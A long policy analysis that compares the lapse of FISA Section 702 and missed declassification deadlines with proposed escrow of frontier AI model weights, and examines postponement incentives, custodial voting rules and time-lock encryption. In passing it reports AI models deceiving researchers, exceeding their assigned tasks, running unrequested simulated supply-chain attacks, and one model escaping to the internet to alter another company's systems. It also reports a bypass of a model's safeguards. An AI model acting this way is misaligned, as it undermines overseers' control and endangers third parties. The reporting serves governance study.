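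House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* says 147 House Democrats voted for renewal in 2024. In April 2026, 42 voted for the three-year bill. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) counts seven for the last extension, on 11 June, the day before Section 702 expired. Republican opposition hardly changed, with 22 against in April and 19 in June. The bills differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the appointment seems to have affected Democratic votes more than any argument about privacy did.

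The two extensions of April 2026 moved the sunset by 53 days in total, whereas George W. Bush's 2003 order gave agencies more than three years. A deadline still looks less firm if Congress can extend it in the middle of the night without a recorded vote, and repeated 45-day extensions could have continued the power for years without reform. But supporters had to win both chambers again after each extension, and they failed the third time because of something that had happened since the second.

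### What kept running after the lapse

The lapse of Section 702 has changed so little because its sunset also had an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order, authorisation or directive already in force continues until its own expiry date. In March 2026, a month before the original deadline, the surveillance court reportedly approved the programme for another year, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027.

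The exception preserves companies' legal protection for handing over customers' data, although Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, thought they would lose it. Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating. During the gap in 2008, a company resisted an instruction issued under the expired Protect America Act, and the court ruled that it could still enforce the instruction. A company that refuses now risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

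In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. The account is third-hand, reported by The Intercept and then by Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, but Clayton was asking for a renewal and had no reason to understate the damage.

The exception weakened the sunset, but it probably also made the lapse easier to vote for. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, guessed at the time that the programme would continue. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told McDaniel that the lapse was "clearly" not a horrific risk, although he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid. If members had expected collection to stop at midnight, some of the 218 who voted no might have voted differently, or Congress might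 have acted before the deadline.

Unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target starting in March, with sworn facts showing probable cause. Getting orders for 350,000 people would be an enormous amount of work, and many of them presumably would not meet that standard. The agencies that want the surveillance would have to do that work. Under the 25-year rule, by contrast, archivists do the remaining work once a page is declassified, and the agency that wanted the page closed loses nothing while the archivists are behind.

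Companies also have an incentive to enforce the expiration of a surveillance law. Customers can sue a company that improperly discloses their messages, so its lawyers will ask which law requires the disclosure. When an agency withholds a declassified page, no third party faces a similar legal risk that would lead it to challenge the agency.

A sunset can't stop a government from claiming the same power on another basis. In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. After 2001, the Bush administration ran warrantless surveillance outside FISA for years before the public learned of it.

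Supporters of Section 702 want Congress to renew it this year rather than wait until March. Democrats won Congress in the November elections, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew the law before January because the new Congress would produce "a very different 702". One option is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. More than 25 civil society groups wrote on 12 November to oppose that because members would not get a separate vote on a warrant requirement. The question was still open on 18 November, and the law was still lapsed on 4 December.

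### A missed declassification deadline

The same programme has a declassification deadline, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The surveillance court issued a ruling on 17 March 2026, apparently the one that approved another year of collection. According to *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026), the law required the government to declassify it by 13 September. Cotton and Mark Warner, the senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked in April for its release within 15 days. The ruling was still secret in November.

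Press reports say the court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging it as a search. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary hostile to the programme, argues that such searches aren't audited and don't appear in the annual count. If so, the FBI's figure of 7,413 for 2025 may be too low.

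The statute expired automatically when Congress missed its June deadline, but the ruling stayed secret after the government missed its September deadline because only the government could release it. Congress is now deciding whether to renew Section 702, and the public can't read the court's latest account of how agencies have used it.

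## Would release dates for escrowed AI weights erode in the same way?

Weights in escrow would be in the same position as that court ruling, because they would stay secret until somebody handed them over. In an escrow with a release date, a developer or its government deposits a copy of the weights with a third party, which must publish the copy or pass it to a named recipient on a date all parties agreed in advance. Software companies sometimes deposit source code on similar terms, so customers can keep a program running if its maker goes out of business.

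Escrow would most obviously appeal to a country that gives up trying to build the most capable AI models under a treaty or a deal with a stronger ally. It would then depend on models running on someone else's computers, and the company running them, or that company's government, could cut off its access.

That fear became more concrete in 2026. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the US government cited national security and a flaw that adversaries might exploit when it issued a directive three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model. Ten days before the directive, a White House order had asked developers to let the government preview their most capable models before any other partner. The threshold for which models count is classified.

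Countries can also fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download. But Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* reports that some American officials suggested restricting Chinese ones in retaliation for alleged copying from American systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, therefore advises governments to treat the availability of any open model as "a policy variable", and to keep the copies they have lawfully obtained and the hardware to run them. An escrow would extend this fallback to models whose weights are unpublished.

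Countries that lead in AI might agree to an escrow because it gives them something to offer other states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that sharing AI resources could persuade states that are not at the forefront to join an agreement.

### What the published proposals offer

None of the published proposals discussed here seems to set a date for transferring a frontier model's weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes fairly close. It describes an American-led partnership that would train a model jointly, then either give users in member states online access or transfer a copy to a licensed body in each state. Uppsala University (2026) also argues for a partnership that would guarantee its members access, starting with a few countries that share the costs and the main decisions. A member with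 a copy would be much safer than one with guaranteed access, because the host could switch off the service.

The treaty drafts that would halt dangerous AI development are less specific about access. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to prevent superintelligent AI, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would stop the dangerous work and let people keep using current AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, also aims to preserve access to the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers. Such a general aim would not entitle any country to a particular model.

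Patell and Guest (2026) use the word "escrow" in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They discuss a deposit of resources, not weights, with repayment due on a calendar date or when AI reaches a stated threshold. They list the idea among their more speculative ones.

Mechanisms from other proposals could help keep escrowed weights safe. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and the model stays unusable outside authorised sites unless an oversight body grants a key. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware custody of weights could let countries verify each other's promises about access. But a locked model stays locked if the body holding the key does nothing, whereas the 25-year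 rule opens a record unless someone acts to keep it closed.

*Position* (2025) would require frontier developers to publish small "analog" versions of their models after a fixed delay intended to address security concerns. Researchers could use these to study how the large models behave, but a country that had given up its own programme would get little else from them.

### How each mechanism might carry over

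No escrow of this kind seems to exist, so the comparisons below are inferences from the archives. Suppose a country ends its frontier programme in 2027. In return, an American developer deposits its best model, finished that June, with an international agency. The agency is to hand over the weights on 1 July 2029.

The agreement would almost certainly include an exemption by subject, letting the depositor refuse release if it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. A model that programs well is also good at finding flaws in other people's programs, so this exemption would arguably apply to nearly every frontier model. The archives can black out a name and release the rest of the page, but nobody can redact a model this way, because its abilities are spread through the weights and a recipient could retrain it to recover what was removed. The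 developer could train a separate version without the dangerous material, but that would be a different and probably weaker model. The escrow would therefore have to release or withhold the whole model, as in pass/fail review of a single document.

The agreement has to say which models it covers, and developers replace their models every few months. If it names one model, the developer can deposit that model and put its effort into a successor. If it covers every model above a capability threshold, someone has to set the threshold and measure models against it, and the US government has already kept one such threshold secret. A model that a company uses internally and never sells might escape both definitions, much as unappraised records escape the 25-year rule.

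The deposit could also be incomplete. The European Open Source AI Index's entry on *Grok 2*, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI published in 2025, lists the finished model's weights but no training code or base model weights. Someone with the finished model can run it, but a country that wanted to build on it would lack the training code and base model weights.

The release might come with conditions too. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence forbids using Grok 2 to train other large models, which a country restarting its programme might want to do. Licences are hard to enforce once the weights are out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models despite a ban in the licence. But a government bound by a treaty would probably be more careful than an anonymous downloader, so the conditions could matter more for escrowed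 weights.

The developer, the government that controls its exports and any ally that helped with training could all claim a say in the release. Campaigners have already proposed shared control over training. Under the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), large permitted training runs would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and members of an executive council could veto the technical body's decisions. If the same rule applied to releases, either country could block a release.

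The agency that holds the weights might also gain a veto. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would keep most frontier computing power in a few secure sites and could halt dangerous activity by restricting access to the models it controls. An organisation with that duty would find it hard to hand over weights it thought dangerous, even once their release date arrived. Referrals between American agencies also cause long delays in declassification, but the delays should be shorter for weights because all the owners could test the same model at once.

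Moving the deadline is probably the mechanism that would carry over most easily. In 2027 the American government needs the other country's signature. By 2029 it has had what it wanted for two years, and the only downside of keeping the weights is some ill will. Clinton's incentives had changed in the same way by 1999, when his deadline had already prompted most of the hiring it was going to.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI weakens such promises. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI may make a country so much richer and stronger that a penalty which looks large today would later look trivial to it. The second, the type shift problem, is that the officials in charge, or their aims, may change before the promise falls due. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain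 from it. Their argument is about rivals, and breaking a promise to an ally would presumably have worse consequences.

The agreement might tie release to an event, promising the weights once "adequate safeguards" exist or once the model is no longer at the frontier. Some developers already prefer a rule like this for their own models. According to the marketing blog SmarterX, the American company Thinking Machines Lab has published a plan that moves from monitored access to full release of the weights and widens access only when the evidence supports it. *Beyond the Binary* likewise ties access to demonstrated safety. This is a sensible way for a developer to decide about its own model. In an agreement between countries, however, it lets the other side's experts decide when the country that stopped its programme gets the weights, with no latest date. French intelligence files that stay closed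 until their methods lose "operational value" have the same weakness.

### How weights differ from old records

Each time the United States extended its declassification deadline, the immediate excuse was that agencies had not finished reading hundreds of millions of pages. A single model creates no such backlog, because a team can test it before the release date and again a year later if necessary. A depositor therefore could not plausibly claim to have run out of time.

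The 25-year rule was also easier to comply with because most of the old pages were harmless, so agencies could release a billion of them while arguing about the rest. The depositor of a model has no easy part to release first, and officials can't show good faith by releasing 60 percent of the weights.

A model is also riskier to publish than a page because other people can modify it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that once weights are out "they can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) reports. Declassified pages can't be recalled either, since researchers may have copied them, but their contents stay the same. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that once someone downloads a frontier model, its developer can no longer watch how people use that copy, cut off an abuser or repair a safeguard. Other people can strip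 out the safety training, connect the model to tools and pass it on without the developer knowing.

Waiting also protects the public less with model weights than with classified documents. Most of the people and plans in a 25-year-old document no longer matter. A two-year-old model can still write working attack code when its weights are released, unless defenders have fixed the flaws it would exploit.

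The recipient, however, is in a stronger position than a historian. A historian usually doesn't know what a closed file contains, but the country in the example knows what it is owed and when, and can answer a delay by restarting its programme. That threat weakens as its engineers find other jobs and its chips go out of date, so a depositor that expected trouble might prefer to postpone late in the term rather than early. A depositor could also wait until the recipient's hospitals and banks depended on the depositor's models, when a quarrel would do even more harm.

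The weights also have to stay secure until the release date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues, according to which it could take many years to secure weights against the most capable states. If spies copied the deposit in 2028, a postponement in 2029 would hurt only the country that had kept the agreement. But a depositor could also cite poor security as a reason to refuse to hand anything over.

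Even weights released on time may be of little use. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K3, recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. A country that had dismantled its frontier programme might not have enough of these, and the government that controls chip exports could block their sale. The weights would then sit unused, like the declassified pages that waited in the National Archives' vaults to be processed.

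### What a delay would cost

The harm from postponing release depends on how often it happens and how quickly the weights lose their value. Suppose officials review the release on the agreed date and every year after that, with an 80 percent chance each time of postponing it another year. The expected number of postponements is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or four. The 80 percent is an assumption, but it roughly fits the history of the Kennedy records, which Presidents postponed five times before Trump ordered the rest released.

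Suppose also that the weights lose half their value to the recipient every six months. A one-year delay then leaves a quarter of the value, and a four-year delay leaves less than half a percent. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of postponement. The last column gives the average value over every possible length of delay, as a percentage of the value on the promised date.

| Chance that each review postpones release | Expected postponements | Chance of release on time | Average value left at release |
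|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 57% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% | 7% |

If the weights have an 80 percent chance of being released late, four-fifths of their remaining value comes from the chance that they arrive on time. A historian can still write a book using a file that arrives four years late, but a model that arrives four years late is worth almost nothing to the country receiving it.

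The whole result depends on the six-month figure, and the best available evidence for it is the gap between closed and open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and says that the gap has held for several years. This is a blogger's round number, and developers may have better models that they haven't released. An open model with the same test scores as a closed one may also be worse at some tasks.

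If the estimate is right, the halving assumption makes the escrow look more useful than it would be. An open model would match the deposited one by about the end of 2027, eighteen months before the handover. Even without a postponement, the model the country received on 1 July 2029 would be well behind what anyone could download.

The escrow is best understood as insurance, since it would be much more useful if open models stopped appearing, for instance because governments had banned them. But the fears that would lead a government to ban open models would also lead it to withhold the escrowed weights, so they would be least likely to be released when the country needed them.

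The same six-month gap weakens the security case for delay. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping the deposited one locked up does little to stop an attacker. The depositor would have to show that its model could do something dangerous that open models could not. That might well be true of some models, particularly if the developers of open models had filtered their training data, but it is a much narrower claim than that the deposited model is dangerous.

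### Promises that developers have made themselves

Developers have promised to release weights before, without any escrow. The table lists four such cases and one cancelled product launch.

| Model | What the developer promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | To discuss its policy again after six months | Full weights after nine months, in November 2019 |
| OpenAI's open model of 2025 | Release in mid-July 2025 | Released on 5 August 2025 |
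| Grok 3 (xAI) | Release in about six months, so around February 2026 | Apparently still closed in mid-2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Weights by the end of October 2026 | Released on 29 October 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | A product launch in October 2026, without weights | Cancelled in September 2026 |

GPT-2 was a text generator that OpenAI thought people might misuse to produce fake news and spam. In February 2019 the company published only a small version. It released larger ones in stages over the year without ever setting a date for the full release, so it had no deadline to miss. When it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

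In 2025 OpenAI set a release date for an open-weight model. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Altman called off the launch, planned for the following week, because his staff needed to run more safety tests, and that he gave no new date. Aidan Clark, the head of research, said "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that the company could not withdraw the model later. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the model came out about three weeks late. This is the clearest case of a developer postponing the release of weights on security grounds. The delay was short, and OpenAI ended it voluntarily.

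xAI's promise had a longer deadline. Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reported in August 2025 that xAI would open Grok 3 within six months. When that period ended in February 2026, someone asked Musk whether the company would open the model, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported his reply and counted it as fulfilling the pledge, although he had released nothing. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* says the model was still closed months later, but it is weak evidence because it is an anonymous summary of a Reddit discussion. If it is correct, the deadline passed without anyone having to announce a postponement, and xAI seems to have given no security reason for the delay.

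Mistral, a French company, opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It kept that promise, though Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the planned date as 27 October, so the release may have slipped by two days. Government authorities and security experts were to test a version with fewer restrictions before the release. Mistral conceded that the model could make real attacks easier and said that it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly. It says the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks in the company's own test, but people with the weights can train the refusals away.

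Mistral's promise ran for only a few weeks, and Chinese open models already scored higher on a widely used index. Both facts probably made the promise easier to keep. Mistral was also trying to win customers by being open, so keeping its word was in its interest.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because nobody would have received its weights. OpenAI planned to put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to s2pmag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a newspaper report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done.

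These cases are too few and too unlike an escrow to estimate how often escrowed releases would be postponed. In none of them had anyone given something up in exchange for the promise, and the longest term was about six months. But they show that relevant facts can appear late. OpenAI cancelled one launch and postponed another within weeks of the planned date, based on tests that could not have been run two years earlier because the models did not exist.

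### The case for a right to postpone

Anyone drafting an escrow in 2027 would have to promise the release of a model whose abilities nobody had fully measured, and the findings of 2026 suggest how much that could matter. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release. It switched off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous cyber requests. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. All of it took place in a simulation. (The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* attributes this result to the cancelled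 model by mistake.)

Someone drafting escrow terms can learn more from tests of the model without classifiers than from tests of the public product. Classifiers run alongside the model on the developer's computers, so a recipient of the weights would not have them unless it installed its own.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that, in biology, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both are the company's own assessments, but it had little reason to exaggerate the first because it had a product to sell.

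A release that goes wrong also costs far more than a delay. Suppose the country values on-time delivery at $10 billion, so that a year's delay costs it $7.5 billion under the halving assumption. If that delay would remove a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it would avoid $10 billion in expected damage, which is more than the delay costs. Much of that damage would fall on countries that never signed the agreement. A depositor would find it hard to defend handing over the weights anyway on the grounds that the contract required it.

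The answer changes if open models already give attackers nine-tenths of the same help, because the delay then prevents only about $1 billion of expected damage and costs $7.5 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show why an honest reviewer would have to compare the deposited model with what is already public, not with a world in which nobody has such a model.

The risk also depends on who receives the weights. The British result is most worrying for a model that anyone can download. A government could run its copy behind classifiers and would have strong reason to keep it from criminals. The remaining dangers are that the government misuses the model or that someone steals it. Theft is a serious worry because weights are hard to secure against the strongest states.

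The security case for postponing release is strongest while nobody else has a comparable model, which is also when the weights are worth most to the country waiting for them. So even a depositor that postponed only for good reasons would tend to keep the weights while they were most valuable and hand them over after open models had caught up.

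## Release schedules that are harder to postpone, and what they cost

An escrow agreement can't remove a depositor's reasons for delaying a release, but it can make delay difficult. Under most of the archive rules, one official could postpone a release by signing an order or not answering an appeal. Suppose again that a country gives up its frontier programme in 2027 and is due to receive a model's weights on 1 July 2029, but by then the depositor would rather keep them.

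### Objections that do not stop the clock

An appeal under Obama's order keeps a record closed until the President answers, whereas the President had only 30 days to overrule the Kennedy Review Board. An escrow for model weights could use a deadline like the Kennedy one. The depositor would have to object by 1 January 2029, and a tribunal would have until 30 June to rule. If the tribunal had not ruled by then, the custodian would release the weights on 1 July. The hearing has to come before the release because a later ruling can't bring the weights back.

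Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a proposed American rule with a similar default. Developers would have to submit frontier models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute considers this a weakness because the review would be only as strong as the centre's staffing. In an escrow, the same default would protect the recipient, because a depositor would gain nothing from a slow tribunal.

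A depositor could still object on the last permitted day, attach thousands of pages of classified test results, and argue that no responsible tribunal could allow the weights to be released without reading those pages. The agreement could address this by barring evidence the depositor had months earlier.

### A closed list of grounds

The list of nine American exemptions is open-ended, because one covers anything a statute forbids releasing, and several depend on a reviewer's judgment of what would "impair" an agency's work. Exemptions that expire on their own, such as the one for war plans still in effect, include a test of whether they still apply.

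In June 2026 the American government restricted two Anthropic models without any published test. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Its letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, so its tests aren't neutral evidence, but there was no agreed standard that could settle the dispute.

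An escrow could let the depositor withhold the weights only if the model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can. Anthropic has similarly proposed judging how serious a bypass is partly by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If it stays that small, a model finished in June 2027 would rarely qualify for withholding on cyber grounds two years later, though the estimate doesn't cover biology.

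The depositor's best chance of evading this rule is in the testing. Models perform better with better tools and more attempts, so a depositor that pushed its own model hard and ran the open ones once would find a gap between them. To prevent this, an outside tester would have to put the same effort into both. A list of dangerous tasks written in 2027 will also miss some dangers nobody has thought of yet, and a general clause to cover them would allow additions to the list.

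### A limit on postponements

The Kennedy Act let the President postpone release without limit, and Presidents set a new date four times. An escrow could instead allow one postponement of up to six months. Under the earlier assumptions, that officials postpone 80 percent of the time and the weights lose half their value every six months, the recipient would get 60 percent of the original value on average, compared with 25 percent if there were no limit. Even if the depositor always used its postponement, the recipient would get half. The length of the postponements matters more than the number allowed. With two postponements of a year each, the recipient would get only 28 percent on average.

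A depositor can get around a limit on postponement by calling the delay something else. In June 2023 Biden set no fifth date for the Kennedy records, but his transparency plans let some redactions stay indefinitely. To prevent this, a drafter could count as delay every day after 1 July 2029 on which the recipient lacks a working copy, whatever the cause. Accidents would then count against the depositor too, but the rule would give it good reason to check that the copy works.

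### Votes to delay, not to release

Under the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a dispute ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the country that had lost. Under the WTO's rules, a ruling stands unless all the participating members oppose it, a method that METI, Japan's trade ministry, describes as "negative consensus." Blocking a ruling is practically impossible because the winner would have to vote against it.

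Yet losing countries found another way to block rulings. Murrill explains in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* that a country can appeal a ruling to a tribunal that may uphold, change or reverse it. Appointing the tribunal's members still required ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the tribunal no longer had enough members to hear appeals. A losing country could still appeal, and the ruling had no effect while the appeal was pending. An escrow can fail in the same way if even one step, such as appointing custodians or approving their budget, still needs everyone's agreement.

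Suppose seven custodians decide whether to release the weights. Under an objection rule, the release goes ahead unless five object, while under an approval rule it goes ahead only if five agree. The table shows how many custodians it takes to change the result. A captured custodian is one who votes as an outsider wants.

| Situation | Stopped only if five object | Released only if five agree |
|---|---|---|
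| Abstentions that block release when all the others want it | No number is enough | 3 |
| Captured custodians who can block release | 5 | 3 |
| One captured custodian opposes release and two abstain | Released | Blocked |
| Abstentions that let release go ahead when all the others oppose it | 3 | No number is enough |
| Captured custodians who can force release | 3 | 5 |

If each custodian independently had a 20 percent chance of missing the vote, and everyone who voted wanted release, the approval rule would block release about 15 percent of the time, while the objection rule never would. But if everyone who voted wanted to stop a dangerous release, the objection rule would fail to stop it about 15 percent of the time.

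How the custodians store the weights can override the objection rule. If the weights are encrypted and opening them takes five of seven key pieces, three custodians can block release by withholding theirs, whatever the agreement says. If three pieces are enough, blocking release takes five missing custodians, but any three could open the deposit early. The objection rule therefore works only if few pieces are required, which raises the risk of theft.

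### A custodian that is still there on the date

The Review Board closed nineteen years before the Kennedy deadline. An escrow custodian needs members whose terms run past the release date, full funding at the start, and a way to replace members that doesn't involve the depositor.

It should also work outside the depositor's legal reach. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A similar order could bar an American custodian's foreign staff from handling the deposit, and perhaps block the handover itself. Under its export law, the United States also claims authority over some American goods after they have left the country, so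 moving the deposit abroad helps less than one might expect.

A powerful depositor could also take the deposit by force. Patell and Guest suggest that a custodian holding money or chips could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack. Destroying weights would suit the depositor, which has its own copy and only wants to keep the recipient from getting one. Copies in several countries would be safer from seizure, with each custodian told to give its copy to the recipient if someone seizes another, but thieves would have more places to try.

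### A price for each postponement

WTO members that ignore a ruling can end up owing compensation or losing trade concessions, and a request to impose such a penalty also passes unless everyone opposes it. An escrow could likewise charge for delay. In the earlier example, a year's delay cost the recipient $7.5 billion. If the depositor owed that sum, it would have reason to postpone only when it expected the delay to prevent more than $7.5 billion of harm to itself. A real danger could meet that threshold, but a vague worry probably would not. However, much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other countries, so the depositor might release something it should hold back.

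A depositor that AI had made much richer might simply pay the penalty for breaking its promise. Patell and Guest, whose aim is to reassure rivals, suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and keep using them remotely. Whoever controls that place could seize the chips if the United States broke its promise. For an escrow, the chips could sit in the recipient country, which would then have hardware to run the weights. They should be there from the start, because a depositor that breaks its promise might also refuse to pay the penalty.

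The depositor could instead be required to offer free use of its newest model during the delay. That might be worth more than two-year-old weights, but the depositor could withdraw it. *Position* proposes that developers publish small "analog" models. One of these would be harder to take back but much less useful.

### Time-lock encryption

With time-lock encryption, no one has to decide whether to release the weights when the release date arrives. The recipient gets the encrypted weights on the day of deposit and can read them without anyone's help, but only after a set time. The closest historical rule is a sunset clause.

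A dishonest depositor could encrypt a damaged copy or a different model, and nobody would find out until 2029. To rule this out, a tester would have to check the weights and watch the encryption.

### A dangerous model on a fixed schedule

A schedule that nobody can stop will release a model even if it is found to be dangerous after its weights are deposited. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta disclosed on 5 August 2026 that one of its models had reached the internet through an outside testing firm's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. By then, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had been available to customers for almost four weeks. Meta could still change or withdraw a model it ran itself, but nobody can change or withdraw weights locked in an escrow with a fixed release date.

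An open letter from Microsoft (2026) opposes a ban on open weights because defenders need models as good as the attackers', but concedes that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes research in which people improved open models with limited computing power and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and cyberattacks. Testing the model at deposit doesn't remove the danger, because whoever gets the weights in 2029 will have two more years of such techniques to use on them.

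The waiting period gives people time to learn about a model's risks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model's may be new. By 2029 people would know far more about a 2027 model than its depositor did, but an unstoppable schedule would prevent them from using that knowledge to delay or cancel its release.

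As a rough illustration using the invented figures, a recipient that would lose $7.5 billion on average to ordinary postponements gains that much if nobody can postpone. This is worthwhile only if the chance of a $1 trillion disaster that a stop would have prevented is below 0.75 percent. Few people would be confident that the chance is that low for the best model of 2027, although few would put it as high as 0.75 percent if equally capable open models were already available. Allowing a permanent stop when six of seven custodians agree and the weights' full value is paid would cover some emergencies, but only if six custodians recognised the danger in time.

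### Pressure before the release date

If a developer can't postpone the release, it can try to make the release less useful, most simply by depositing a weaker or older model and keeping its best one for internal use. The agreement could require the developer to deposit the best model it has on the deposit date, including internal models, with an outside tester determining which is best. But a developer that knew the date could still keep its next model out of the deposit by finishing it a month later.

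Developers have commercial reasons to try this. The Manhattan Institute says the leading American laboratories don't openly release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to copy a better one. Laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft. The institute proposes that those claiming it be required to release "capable" open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. That is closer to an approval rule than to automatic release, and laboratories would argue about what "capable" means.

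A developer in an ordinary escrow can deposit once, get what it wanted and refuse the next deposit. Tying the exemption to continuing releases discourages this, because a laboratory that stops would presumably lose it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states may trust conditions that worked in earlier agreements and avoid ones that failed, so if an escrow's first release went badly for either side, there might not be a second.

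A recipient also needs chips and software to run the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For an escrow, the obvious chokepoint is the chips, since the depositor's government could still refuse to license their export. To guard against this, the recipient would need the hardware, the programs that run the model, and a demonstration that they work together before it gave anything up.

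Governments can also change the law. In the United States a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in domestic courts, so Congress could forbid the handover in 2028 even if the escrow agreement required it. An American custodian would then risk prison by honouring the agreement. Policy can also change quickly. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that some officials in Washington have considered restricting open-weight models, while the White House told companies in August 2026 that its new testing programme would not cover Chinese ones. Nobody drafting an escrow in 2027 could know which view would prevail by 2029. A copy already abroad, or an encrypted copy the recipient already holds, is safer from a new law.

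### Running the model for the recipient

Served access avoids much of the danger. The developer runs the model on its own computers and the recipient sends it requests, so the weights never leave those computers. The developer keeps the control over misuse that it loses with published weights. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The recipient can also use the current model instead of one that is two years old, so it may get more from served access than from the weights while the service lasts.

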